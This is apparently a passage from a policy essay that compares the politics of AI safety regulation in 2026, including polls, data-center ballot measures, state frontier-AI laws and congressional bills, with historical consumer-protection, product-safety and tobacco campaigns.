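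Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) took the exit poll more literally, because a majority had called data centers a top issue. But in the same NBC poll, about 90 percent called government corruption and the cost of living top issues, and more than 70 percent said the same of the war in Iran and immigration enforcement. According to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), about four in ten voters named the economy as the country's most important issue, and about three in ten named the state of democracy. When TrueDot asked what Washington should make a priority in 2027, 10 percent chose data centers. In a 1970 Gallup poll, 53 percent put pollution among their top three. The two questions were worded differently, but the gap is probably too large for wording to explain all of it.

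### Power bills, jobs, children and extinction

All the questions in the table are about data centers, alone or together with AI, and people can oppose a data center without fearing AI. When TrueDot asked voters what worried them most about data centers, 23 percent said higher electricity bills. Harm from AI and strain on the power grid each got 15 percent, and water use got 13 percent.

Many people also worry about losing control of AI. In Quinnipiac's September polling, 73 percent of voters were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. In the AP-NORC survey, about eight in ten adults said keeping AI under human control should be a high government priority, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. So people don't seem to regard catastrophe as a fringe concern. But respondents were asked about extinction rather than raising it themselves, and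 they gave up nothing by saying it concerned them. None of these polls measures how many people would base their vote on it.

Worries about jobs and children are easier to turn into political action. A worker who expects to lose a job has a personal stake, which Olson thought members of large groups usually lack. Parents have sued AI companies over the suicides of teenagers who had confided in chatbots, and California passed a law on companion chatbots in 2025. These cases have identifiable victims, as did many of the scandals that led to safety laws. But a law that protects teenagers from chatbots, or workers from layoffs, need not require companies to test whether their models could help someone build a weapon.

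### Forty-seven votes on data centers

On November 3, voters in ten states decided 47 local measures on data centers, by Lundry's count, and the side that wanted restrictions won 46 of them. Restrictions won 73 percent of about 260,000 votes. CNBC counted 41 measures, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026).

The city council in Wilmington, Ohio, rezoned about 546 acres of farmland for data centers. The developer's deal reportedly collapsed over the summer, but voters still overturned the rezoning with about 80 percent of the vote. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) cites electricity costs, land use and local control as the main reasons.

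Support for restriction was higher when voters were asked about data centers or specific projects than when they were asked only about the approval process. Advisory votes on whether people wanted data centers in their area averaged 81 percent for restriction, and votes on specific projects averaged 79 percent. Five measures that changed only the approval process and did not mention data centers averaged 51 percent. One of these was the movement's only defeat, in Harwood, North Dakota, where about 75 percent of voters rejected a rule requiring an independent review and a public hearing for large industrial projects.

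This is a warning for the safety movement, because most of what it wants, such as audits, incident reports and published safety plans, also concerns process. The comparison is rough. Five small-town zoning votes are very little evidence, and Quinnipiac found wide support for "guardrails," though nobody had spent millions of dollars telling its respondents that guardrails would make them worse off.

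Opposition to data centers also grows as they get closer to home. In a Stockton University poll that Lundry cites, New Jersey voters split 40 to 40 on data centers nationally, but 52 percent opposed them in the state and 65 percent in their own town. The risk of an AI catastrophe isn't tied to a place, so campaigns against it can't draw on this kind of local opposition.

### Are the parties bidding?

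Neither party has a secure lead on AI. A New York Times/Siena poll in mid-September gave Republicans a small advantage (Rothschild, 2026, *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*). Two weeks later, a Quinnipiac University poll found Democrats ahead, 42 to 29 percent. An AP-NORC poll that offered "neither" as an answer found that 23 percent trusted Democrats more, 21 percent trusted Republicans more and 39 percent trusted neither. Both parties could therefore gain from taking up the issue, as both could on pollution in 1970.

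Democrats have started competing for votes on the issue of data centers. Their winning candidates for governor in Texas, Ohio and Georgia all took a hard line, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). Republicans have good reason to do the same, because 62 percent of Republican voters in the CBS exit poll opposed a data center in their community. But these voters mostly backed Republican candidates anyway, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), so Republicans have a less urgent need to match the Democrats.

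Politicians compete much less over catastrophic risk, which President Trump has dismissed. Only 31 percent of adults approved of how Trump was handling AI, so a rival has a clear opportunity to challenge him on it. But no Democrat has yet made AI safety a personal cause to the extent that Muskie did with pollution.

Democrats won control of Congress in November (Chow, 2026, *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*), so from January 2027 they will face a Republican president, as they did in 1970. Nixon's example suggests that Trump could sign an AI safety law without believing in the danger. But Nixon was running for reelection, and Trump can't run again. Republicans who hope to succeed him in 2028 have more reason to compete on AI safety, but they can't yet sign bills into law.

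Politicians could also compete over issues other than AI safety. In 1970 Nixon and Muskie were adding to the same bill, and each stricter version gave the public more of what it wanted. In 2026 politicians can satisfy many angry voters by blocking a data center or promising lower electricity bills, and neither would require a company to show that its models are safe.

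## Lawmakers and officials who take up the cause

Warren Magnuson, a Democrat from Washington State, had chaired the Senate Commerce Committee for seven years before he showed much interest in consumers. The committee dealt mostly with airlines, shipping and fisheries, and Magnuson specialized in bringing federal money to his state. In 1962 he nearly lost his seat to a little-known minister. An aide, Gerald Grinstein, persuaded him that he needed a new reputation and could earn one by protecting consumers. In 1968 Magnuson ran on the slogan "Keep the big boys honest" and won almost two-thirds of the vote.

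Michael Pertschuk joined the committee's staff in 1964. He was a young lawyer who had worked on smoking policy for Senator Maurine Neuberger of Oregon, and he soon led the committee's consumer work. Over the next 11 years, the committee produced laws on cigarette labels, car safety, packaging, flammable clothing, gas pipelines, childproof medicine bottles, household products and warranties.

### What a committee chairman can supply

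An outsider such as Nader can collect evidence, but only a member of Congress can introduce a bill, and a committee chairman has the most say over whether anyone considers it. Magnuson could call hearings, which gave reporters something to cover and made executives answer questions in public. He could also schedule a vote while the public was still angry.

His staff did most of the work. The political scientist David Price, who studied three Senate committees in the 1960s, found that aides on the Finance Committee saw themselves as neutral experts who answered senators' questions. Aides on Commerce, whom Price called policy entrepreneurs, went looking for problems and then for senators who would take them up.

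These lawmakers and officials also wrote the text of the laws. As the committee finished the car safety bill in 1966, Pertschuk went back and forth between Nader in one room and the carmakers' lawyer, Lloyd Cutler, in another, trying out wording on each. The carmakers could afford far more lawyers than Nader could, but at that moment he had the same access to Pertschuk as they did.

Magnuson also shared credit generously. He let Philip Hart of Michigan lead on packaging and Frank Moss of Utah on cigarettes, and the 1975 warranty law is named after both Magnuson and Moss. A senator whose name is on a bill has a reason to defend it when lobbyists try to weaken it.

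It's hard to say how much Magnuson's support mattered. He held the same chairmanship before 1962 but produced few consumer laws, so his change of interest probably made a difference. But the Democrats' landslide of 1964 came soon afterward and would have made any chairman look more effective. Baumgartner and colleagues found that having more allies at the level of committee chair made little difference to who won, but they studied only issues that lobbyists were already working on. A chairman may contribute most by getting an issue to that stage.

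### Counting injuries from household goods

Magnuson began his work on household goods with a study. Congress had passed narrow laws on particular dangers, such as refrigerators that trapped children inside, but no agency was responsible for consumer products in general, and nobody had a good count of the injuries. In 1967 Congress approved Magnuson's proposal for a temporary, seven-member National Commission on Product Safety.

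This study helped advance the law, although industries often ask for studies to delay legislation. One reason was its chairman, Arnold Elkind, a New York lawyer who represented injured people. The commission held hearings around the country, where witnesses described children scalded by hot-water vaporizers and people who had walked through glass doors. It also recommended a law on dangerous toys, which Congress passed in 1969, before the commission had finished its work.

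The final report, published in June 1970, estimated that accidents involving household products injured 20 million Americans a year, permanently disabled 110,000 and killed 30,000, at a cost of more than $5.5 billion. It listed 16 kinds of product as unreasonably dangerous, including lawn mowers, ladders, color televisions and wringer washing machines. The report also concluded that the industry's voluntary standards were inadequate, and it included a draft bill.

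The injury figures covered all accidents associated with a product, whether or not anything was wrong with it, so they didn't show how many injuries better design could prevent. A fall from a sound ladder counted the same as a fall from one that broke, and no design standard would prevent every fall from a sound ladder. But critics of the bill had no better figures, and 30,000 deaths was more than half the number killed on the roads.

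By 1971 the argument was mostly about who should regulate. The Nixon administration wanted to give the job to the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare. Consumer advocates thought the department was too close to industry and wanted an independent agency. The Senate's bill would also have moved food and drug regulation to the new agency.

In the House, John Moss of California led the work on the bill. His counsel, Michael Lemov, had helped write the commission's recommendations as its general counsel and now helped turn them into law. Both chambers passed their versions by more than six to one. The House version kept the independent agency but left food and drug regulation where it was, and the Senate accepted this. Nixon signed the Consumer Product Safety Act in October 1972, less than two weeks before he was reelected.

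The act created a five-member commission that could set mandatory safety standards, ban products and order recalls. Companies had to tell it promptly about serious defects. Congress left out cigarettes and guns, and the commission's use of its powers was less encouraging than the act itself.

### The agency that lost

Consumer advocates also wanted a Consumer Protection Agency whose lawyers would argue for consumers before other federal agencies and in court. It would have had no regulatory power of its own. If airlines asked the Civil Aeronautics Board for higher fares, for example, the agency could have opposed them and sued if the board ignored the evidence. It would have cost about $15 million a year. Nader's supporters mailed nickels to undecided members of Congress to show how little that was per person.

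| Year | Votes | What stopped the bill |
|---|---|---|
| 1970 | Senate, 74 to 4 | A tie in the House Rules Committee |
| 1971–72 | House, 344 to 44 | A Senate filibuster |
| 1974 | House, 293 to 94 | A Senate filibuster |
| 1975 | Senate, 61 to 28; House, 208 to 199 | President Ford's threat of a veto |
| 1978 | House, 189 to 227 | The House vote itself |

By 1977 the bill seemed to have the support it had lacked. Jimmy Carter wanted to sign it, and the Democrats had huge majorities. The unions and the Speaker of the House, Tip O'Neill, also supported it. But on February 8, 1978, the House voted it down, with about 100 Democrats against.

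In *Fluctuating Fortunes* (1989), the political scientist David Vogel attributes defeats like this one to the growth of business lobbying. He argues that companies lost so often between 1966 and 1972 partly because they had not needed to organize before. The heads of the largest corporations then founded the Business Roundtable in 1972 and lobbied in person. According to Vogel, the number of firms with registered lobbyists in Washington grew from 175 in 1971 to nearly 2,500 in 1982. The number of corporate political action committees, which collect money from managers and shareholders and give it to candidates, grew from 89 at the end of 1974 to 1,206 at the end of 1980.

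Both counts need some care, because many lobbyists ignored the weak 1946 law that required them to register, and new election rules in the mid-1970s made the committees easier to set up. Still, better record-keeping can't plausibly explain a fourteenfold increase.

Companies also borrowed their opponents' methods. They asked local business owners to call their representatives instead of relying on a few Washington lawyers. Several hundred firms and trade associations joined the campaign against the Consumer Protection Agency, and the Roundtable hired former Watergate prosecutor Leon Jaworski to speak against the agency. O'Neill said he had not seen such extensive lobbying in 25 years.

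Vogel thinks the economy also helped business, because people are more willing to impose costs on companies when they take growth for granted. They stopped taking it for granted after the 1973 oil crisis and the recession that followed.

Another explanation is that the early votes overstated support for the bill. If members expected a filibuster or a veto to kill it, they could please consumer groups by voting for it without having to live with the agency. Once Carter was ready to sign, a vote in favor could create the agency. This probably explains some of the lost support, but the vote counts suggest that it explains only a little. The bill lost 85 votes in the House between 1974 and 1975, even though Ford had promised a veto and the Democrats had just gained dozens of seats. It lost only 19 more once Carter was in office. The timing fits Vogel's account better, though the recession and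 the growth of lobbying happened together, and this one bill can't separate their effects.

A general turn against government, which many people blamed at the time, can't have doomed every bill. In 1974 carmakers had to fit new cars with a device that stopped the engine from starting until the driver buckled up, and drivers hated it so much that Congress banned the requirement within the year. But in 1977 Congress passed a strict law on strip mining over the coal industry's objections.

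The proposed agency also had weaknesses. The proposal was about procedure, so its supporters couldn't point to a victim such as a scalded child. Carter had already put consumer advocates in charge of existing agencies (Pertschuk went to the Federal Trade Commission), and members of Congress could reasonably ask why consumers needed another agency. Nader also annoyed several wavering liberals by attacking them by name.

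I find the bill's breadth the most useful comparison with the earlier laws.

The car safety law threatened four companies, and the product safety law threatened a scattered group of manufacturers. But the bill to create an agency that could intervene in any federal decision gave every regulated industry a reason to fight it. The bill exempted labor disputes, which kept the unions' support but let opponents call it unfair.

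### California and New York

The first lawmakers to do for AI what Magnuson did for household goods were state legislators. In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write a safety plan before training, be able to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors every year. The bill would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage.

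Wiener weakened the bill that August to reduce opposition from AI companies. He dropped a proposed new state agency and limited the attorney general's power to sue before harm occurred. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September. He objected that it singled out the largest models, even when used for harmless purposes, and ignored smaller ones that might be dangerous.

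Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice. Wiener introduced a modest bill, SB 53, in early 2025 and expanded it in July, a few weeks after the experts recommended more transparency. The timing was clever because it let Newsom sign a bill that followed his own experts' report. He signed it on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

SB 53 requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. They must report serious safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, and may not punish employees who warn of serious dangers. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation. Wiener had already dropped the shutdown requirement and the ban on releasing dangerous models, and during the 2025 session he also removed a requirement for outside audits.

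In New York, Alex Bores, a state assembly member with a computer science degree, and State Senator Andrew Gounardes sponsored the RAISE Act, which the legislature passed in June 2025. It barred companies from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million after that. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December, after the sponsors agreed to amendments that brought it close to California's law. The amendments removed the ban on release and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. New York kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which is shorter than California's. Bores went on to run for Congress in a race that attracted heavy spending from both sides of the AI debate.

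Both sponsors got a law passed by giving up the strictest parts of their proposals. In 1966 and 1970, by contrast, the bills grew stricter as they moved through Congress. But a published safety plan gives later lawmakers something to build on, and Illinois passed its own frontier AI bill in 2026.

### Who gets to regulate

Opponents of these laws have tried to block them all at once through federal preemption. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws in a large budget bill. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove it. Republican leaders tried again that autumn to add a ban, this time to the annual defense bill, and failed.

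President Trump then acted without Congress, signing an executive order on December 11, 2025. It directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the Commerce Department to list the state laws it considered burdensome. The order also threatened to withhold some broadband money from states with such laws, and it asked for a bill to preempt state AI laws, with exceptions for matters such as child safety. An executive order can't override a state law by itself, so its effect depends on judges, on states' fear of losing money, or on Congress.

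The 2025 ban would have put nothing in place of the state laws, but the next proposal offered federal safety rules in exchange. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act in June 2026. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the draft would have overridden state laws on the development of AI models for three years, but not laws on how people use them. Developers with revenue above $500 million would have had to publish safety frameworks, with fines of up to $1 million a day for violations.

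The draft defined a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable danger of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in property damage, which is very close to California's definition. In a question-and-answer sheet, the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) said the draft would "federalize" the laws of California, New York and Illinois, avoiding the word "preemption." The draft would also have authorized $100 million a year for the Commerce Department's AI testing center, which was getting $15 million.

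Safety groups objected to the draft's preemption of state laws. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation called preemption a "generational mistake" because it would turn the minimum set by state laws into a federal maximum. His group ran advertisements in Trahan's home state. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework proposed so far, but judged that it would do more harm than good unless Congress fixed the preemption provision.

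This disagreement is partly about what Congress will do after it passes a weak law. If Congress will strengthen the law later, as it could with the car standards of 1966, three years without new state laws is a small loss. But if Congress passes one law and loses interest, the states will have missed the years when they were most likely to act.

### The bills in Congress

In July Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes duties that grow with the size of the developer, including risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports. The audits go beyond what SB 53 requires. The bill kept the three-year preemption, but some independent AI safety organizations still supported it, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Trahan, Beyer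 Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026). The movement therefore does not agree on whether to accept preemption in exchange for these duties.

After the Hugging Face breach, Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, tried to add rules on containing models during tests to the FRONTIER Act and pressed for a committee vote in September (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). This matches Kingdon's idea of a policy window, in which a bill is ready when the event arrives. But *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by mid-September. Trahan and nine colleagues, three of them Republicans, wrote to House leaders asking them to move faster. Speaker Mike Johnson thought the companies could regulate themselves, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress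 far from erecting guardrails* (2026).

The Senate talks that stalled in September involved more powerful people. John Thune, the Republican majority leader, and Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Commerce Committee, were negotiating with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report on their draft, which would have required developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophe and let the government block the release of a model it judged unsafe. A company could have challenged the decision in federal court. The draft would also have overridden state AI laws.

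In principle, the proposal was stricter than anything California or New York had enacted. But the negotiators had published no text, had not settled how much power the government would get, and disagreed about who should run the safety tests. Cruz had already canceled one committee meeting on AI bills before the August recess.

Other members offered smaller bills. Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, wanted the Energy Department to test advanced models for dangers such as loss of control. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, proposed requiring a "kill switch" and letting the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns. A bill by John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, would have left the companies in control of the switch.

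On November 19, after the election, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Utah Republican Celeste Maloy released an outline of the SAFE AI Act. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) lists safety frameworks, incident reports, outside checks and civil penalties. The government would also get emergency authority to stop a model that posed a serious and immediate danger. States could set stronger rules, which avoids the safety groups' main objection to the FRONTIER Act but also removes the companies' main benefit from a federal law. The sponsors had not yet published the full text.

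| Text | Main requirements | State laws | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California | Safety plan, shutdown ability, audits, no release of unreasonably dangerous models | – | Vetoed in 2024 |
| SB 53, California | Published safety plan, incident reports, whistleblower protection | – | In force |
| RAISE Act, New York | Similar to SB 53, with faster incident reports | – | Takes effect in January 2027 |
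| FRONTIER Act, House | Safety frameworks, audits, incident reports | Overrides laws on AI development for three years | Introduced |
| Senate draft | Duty to prevent catastrophe, power to block releases | Overrides state AI laws | No text published |
| SAFE AI Act, House | Safety frameworks, incident reports, outside checks, emergency power to stop a model | Allows stronger state laws | Outline only |

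AI safety therefore had plenty of willing sponsors in 2026, including Republicans, but no committee chairman who, like Magnuson, was determined to pass a strong bill and had the president's support.

### A Democratic Congress and a veto

That may partly change in January 2027, when Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee and, like Magnuson, a senator from Washington State, could return as its chair. She was not part of the talks with Thune. In October she published six principles for AI laws. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026) includes a demand that no covered model be released until an independent audit confirms that it meets federal standards, which would bring back something like the strictest part of SB 1047. An aide told Roll Call that the penalties were still undecided and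 could be civil or criminal (*Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026).

Other Democrats are preparing bills on independent testing, consumer protection and companies' liability for harm, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026). A chair can hold hearings on such bills and bring them to a vote in committee. But Democrats will need Republican support to overcome a Senate filibuster before a bill can reach the president.

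Trump has written that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. If he vetoed an AI bill, supporters would need two-thirds of those voting in each chamber to override him, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. A party with 230 House seats would need 60 votes from the other side. When Nixon vetoed the Clean Water Act in October 1972 because of its cost, both chambers overrode him within a day. The votes were 52 to 12 in the Senate and 247 to 23 in the House, and no AI bill has shown support on that scale.

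The threat of a veto will also make votes in 2027 harder to interpret. As with the Consumer Protection Agency, members may vote for a strict AI bill because they expect Trump to stop it. A large majority in the House would then be weak evidence of what Congress would pass under a president willing to sign.

Congress can do some useful things without Trump's signature. Committees can hold hearings and subpoena documents. Democrats can also refuse to pass preemption, which leaves the laws in California and New York in place unless a court strikes them down.

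The easiest new laws to pass are probably those that make permanent something the administration already does. Hawley has said the government is testing models informally and that he would like to "firm it up." Congress might fund the Commerce Department's testing center through a spending or defense bill that Trump would be reluctant to veto. A law creating a power to block model releases looks much harder to pass, although Thune and Cruz were at least willing to discuss such a power.

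The most plausible larger law would resemble the FRONTIER Act, requiring audits and incident reports in exchange for some limit on state laws. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) expects the veto to push Congress toward light regulation. Democrats also have some leverage, because Trump wants preemption and can't get it from Congress without them. They could insist on stronger audits, a narrower definition of the state laws affected, or an expiration date. If a three-year limit on state laws took effect in 2027, it would end in 2030, under a different president.

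## Lawsuits as a substitute for lobbying money

In June 1964, five months after the Surgeon General's report on smoking, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered cigarette companies to put a health warning on every pack and in every advertisement. The companies went to Congress, where members from tobacco states held important committee posts. A 1965 labeling law replaced the FTC's rule with a mild caution on the pack and barred federal agencies and the states from requiring warnings in advertisements until mid-1969. In *The Atlantic*, Elizabeth Drew called it a "quiet victory" for the cigarette lobby. The law also helped the companies in court, because a smoker who had seen the caution on every pack could hardly claim not to know the risk.

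Advocates who lose in Congress can still sue. A committee chairman can ignore their letters, but a company has to answer a lawsuit and a judge has to rule on it. If the case goes ahead, it reaches discovery, when each side must hand over relevant documents and testimony. Lawyers may work for a share of the winnings, so the people suing don't need money. A company that faces large enough damages may agree to changes that no legislature would have ordered.

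The lawyers' share, called a contingency fee, partly solves Olson's free-rider problem. Suppose a law firm would keep a third of any winnings and thinks a case has a one in ten chance of winning $300 million. The case is worth $10 million to the firm on average, so spending $5 million on it makes sense. The claim may belong to thousands of people who would never organize, but the firm has enough at stake to pay for the whole case itself.

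### A letter to a television station

In December 1966 John Banzhaf, a 26-year-old lawyer, asked WCBS-TV in New York for free airtime to answer its cigarette commercials. He relied on the Fairness Doctrine, a Federal Communications Commission (FCC) rule that required a station that aired one side of a controversial public issue to make time for the other. According to the appeals court's ruling (reproduced on Justia), Banzhaf objected to every commercial that presented smoking as manly, sophisticated or part of a full life.

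The station refused, and Banzhaf complained to the FCC. In June 1967 the FCC ruled that stations with cigarette commercials had to give significant time, though not equal time, to the case against smoking. Banzhaf had filed a complaint rather than a lawsuit, but the agency still had to decide it. A federal appeals court upheld the decision in November 1968. According to the Schaffer Library of Drug Policy, the court said cigarettes might pose "a danger to life itself."

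The industry's 1965 victory did not protect it from the free messages. In a 1969 notice, the FCC argued that Congress had chosen to educate smokers intensively rather than restrict cigarette advertising, and that the messages were part of that education.

Health charities and the Public Health Service supplied the messages. In one, the actor William Talman, who played the prosecutor on *Perry Mason*, told viewers he was dying of lung cancer. The three big networks aired about 1,300 messages in 1968 and 1,560 in 1970. No health charity could have afforded the airtime, which the Cato Institute values at $50 million a year. Another estimate for 1970 is $75 million, about a third of the value of the cigarette commercials.

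Smoking fell while the messages were on the air, as the Department of Agriculture's estimates show.

| Year | Cigarettes per adult | Free antismoking messages |
|---|---|---|
| 1966 | 4,287 | Not required |
| 1967 | 4,280 | Required from June |
| 1968 | 4,186 | Required |
| 1969 | 3,993 | Required |
| 1970 | 3,985 | Required |
| 1971 | 4,037 | Far fewer, after the advertising ban |
| 1972 | 4,043 | Far fewer |
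| 1973 | 4,148 | Far fewer |

Cigarette consumption per adult fell about 7 percent in three years, then recovered more than half of the loss. States were also raising cigarette taxes, which must have contributed to the drop. But they kept raising them through 1972, so taxes don't explain why smoking increased again.

The messages may have lost their effect with repetition. A letter in Regulation's *Cigarette Advertising* pointed out that the trend from 1968 to 1970 was uneven, with nearly all of the decline in the table coming in the first two years. The Berkeley Media Studies Group (2004) gives a larger figure for the antismoking campaign as a whole, calculating that consumption would have been 20 to 30 percent higher in 1975 if the trend before 1964 had continued. That is a big assumption, since the trend might have slowed anyway.

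### Why the companies gave up television

In February 1969 the FCC proposed to ban cigarette commercials. A government legal opinion, the Knight Institute's *Opinion on certain legal questions*, concluded that the agency had the power to do so. That July the cigarette companies told a Senate subcommittee that they would voluntarily stop advertising on air if Congress let them do it together without breaking antitrust law. By then the ban's main opponents were broadcasters, who stood to lose the advertising revenue.

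Nixon signed the ban on broadcast cigarette advertising in April 1970. It took effect on January 2, 1971, which let the networks sell one last day of commercials during the New Year's football games. Broadcasters sued, but in *Capital Broadcasting Company v. Mitchell* (1971) a federal court upheld the ban, holding that they had lost only revenue and could still say whatever they liked about smoking.

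Once the cigarette commercials stopped, stations no longer had to balance them. In another 1971 case, Judge Butzner confirmed that a station could air antismoking messages without giving the cigarette companies time to reply. But the station could also choose to air very few of these messages, at hours when few people were watching.

The companies probably benefited from the ban. If cigarette advertising mostly moves smokers from one brand to another, as the letter in *Regulation* argued, the ban ended an expensive contest among them and removed messages that persuaded people to quit. The companies also moved some of the money elsewhere. Total cigarette advertising fell by only 20 to 30 percent between 1970 and 1971, according to the National Cancer Institute's *The Role of the Media* (2020). Several economists who studied the ban in the 1970s questioned whether it was worth losing the free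 anti-smoking messages. The case for the ban is that fewer children grew up watching cigarette commercials, but the effect on smoking would take decades to appear and is hard to measure.

### Storm King and DDT

Environmental groups turned to the courts in the same years. First they needed standing, the right to bring a case, which usually belonged to people who had lost money or property. In 1965 a federal appeals court let a citizens' group challenge the license for a power plant at Storm King Mountain on the Hudson River, although its members mainly wanted to protect the scenery. In 1972 the Supreme Court limited standing by requiring the Sierra Club to show that its own members used the valley it was suing to protect, not just that the club cared about it. The club met this requirement easily by rewriting its complaint.

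The campaign against the pesticide DDT began with a 1966 suit against the mosquito control commission of Suffolk County, New York. The judge temporarily blocked the spraying but later decided that legislators should settle the question. The county stopped using DDT anyway. Scientists who had worked on the case founded the Environmental Defense Fund in 1967 and took their evidence to Washington. In January 1971, an appeals court ordered the new Environmental Protection Agency to start proceedings to withdraw DDT from sale. The agency banned nearly all uses in June 1972.

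The fight over DDT took six years. The power company at Storm King didn't give up until 1980, though delay is often as good as a win for a group that wants to stop a project. In both federal cases, the groups asked a judge to make an agency apply a law that Congress had already passed. Foundations later paid for law firms that specialized in such cases.

### Forty years of defeats

Smokers began suing cigarette companies in 1954. Over the next 40 years they brought about 800 claims and won twice, but appeals courts overturned both verdicts.

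When sued by people who had started smoking before the 1960s, the tobacco companies said they could not have known that cigarettes caused cancer. They said people who smoked later had known the risk and accepted it. They also refused to settle and contested every point until the other side ran out of money. In 1988, a lawyer for R.J. Reynolds, borrowing from General Patton, boasted that the company won by making its opponents spend all of their money. A contingency fee doesn't help if the company can make a case cost more than the plaintiff could win.

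Rose Cipollone of New Jersey began smoking in 1942 and died of lung cancer in 1984. In 1988 a jury awarded her husband $400,000, the first such award against a cigarette company, although the jurors found her 80 percent responsible. An appeals court overturned the award. In 1992 the Supreme Court held that the second labeling law, which Congress had passed along with the broadcast ban, blocked claims that the companies should have given stronger warnings after 1969. The ruling still allowed fraud claims, but the family's lawyers dropped the nine-year-old case.

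### The states were not smokers

In May 1994 Mike Moore, the attorney general of Mississippi, sued the cigarette companies for what the state had spent on treating poor people with smoking-related diseases. The idea came from a small-town lawyer who had visited a friend's dying mother and wondered why taxpayers were paying her hospital bills. Because the plaintiff was the state, the companies couldn't argue to a jury that the plaintiff had chosen to smoke. The claim was also large enough to attract wealthy trial lawyers, who paid the costs in return for a share of any winnings. By the middle of 1997 about 40 states had sued.

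The economist Kip Viscusi questioned whether smoking had cost the states any money. Smokers die younger, so they collect less in pensions and nursing home care, and he calculated that this saved governments more than smoking cost them. This was an awkward defense for a company to present to a jury. The calculation also covers only public budgets, which the states were suing over, while most people objected to smoking for other reasons.

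### What the documents showed

In the same month as Moore's suit, Stanton Glantz, a tobacco researcher at the University of California, San Francisco, received a box of papers belonging to the cigarette company Brown & Williamson. The sender used the name "Mr. Butts." Merrell Williams, a paralegal, had secretly copied thousands of pages while sorting documents for the company's defense against smokers' suits. In a 1963 memo, the company's top lawyer had written that it was in the business of selling nicotine, "an addictive drug." A few weeks before the box arrived, the heads of seven tobacco companies had told a House subcommittee under oath that they did not believe nicotine was addictive.

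Discovery produced far more documents than the leak did. Minnesota's attorney general, Hubert Humphrey III, sued in August 1994 and obtained about 35 million pages, including research on smoking among teenagers. The documents weakened the argument that smokers had made an informed choice, because they showed companies publicly denying what their own scientists and lawyers had told them. The courts don't deserve all the credit, since Williams broke his confidentiality agreement to leak his papers, but he had papers to copy only because smokers kept suing.

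### The bill that died in the Senate

In June 1997 the largest tobacco companies and the attorneys general announced a deal, a year after Liggett, a small rival, had settled separately. The companies would pay $368.5 billion over 25 years and accept regulation by the FDA. In return they wanted protection, which only Congress could grant, from class actions (in which many people sue as one group) and from punitive damages for past conduct.

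John McCain, an Arizona Republican who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote a bill that raised the price to about $516 billion and gave the companies much less protection. The committee approved it 19 to 1 in April 1998. The companies then withdrew from the deal and spent about $40 million on advertisements that attacked the bill as a tax on working people. They also reported spending more than $60 million on lobbying that year. On June 17 supporters got 57 votes to end debate, three fewer than they needed, and the bill died.

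Like the fight over California's Proposition 99, this one is a better test of money's influence than the car safety law. The industry won despite one of the worst corporate scandals in American history. But it needed only 41 senators to block the bill, and status quo bias favored it. Many Republicans also disliked the tax for their own reasons.

Health groups had disagreed about what to accept. Former Surgeon General C. Everett Koop and former FDA head David Kessler opposed giving the industry any protection from lawsuits, while the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids had helped negotiate the original deal. Michael Pertschuk, who had drafted consumer laws for Senator Magnuson, argued in *Smoke in Their Eyes* (2001) that the movement threw away the best deal it was likely to get. Congress did not give the FDA authority over cigarettes until 2009, which supports his argument. But individual smokers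 kept their right to sue, and some later won large verdicts.

### The Master Settlement Agreement

Four states, including Mississippi and Minnesota, had already settled on their own for about $36 billion in total. On November 23, 1998, the other 46 signed the Master Settlement Agreement with the four largest companies. The agreement did not need approval from Congress. The states dropped their claims, and the companies agreed to pay about $206 billion over 25 years and to keep paying after that. The companies also gave up billboards, cartoon characters and branded clothing, closed their lobbying group, the Tobacco Institute, put their documents online and paid for a national antismoking campaign.

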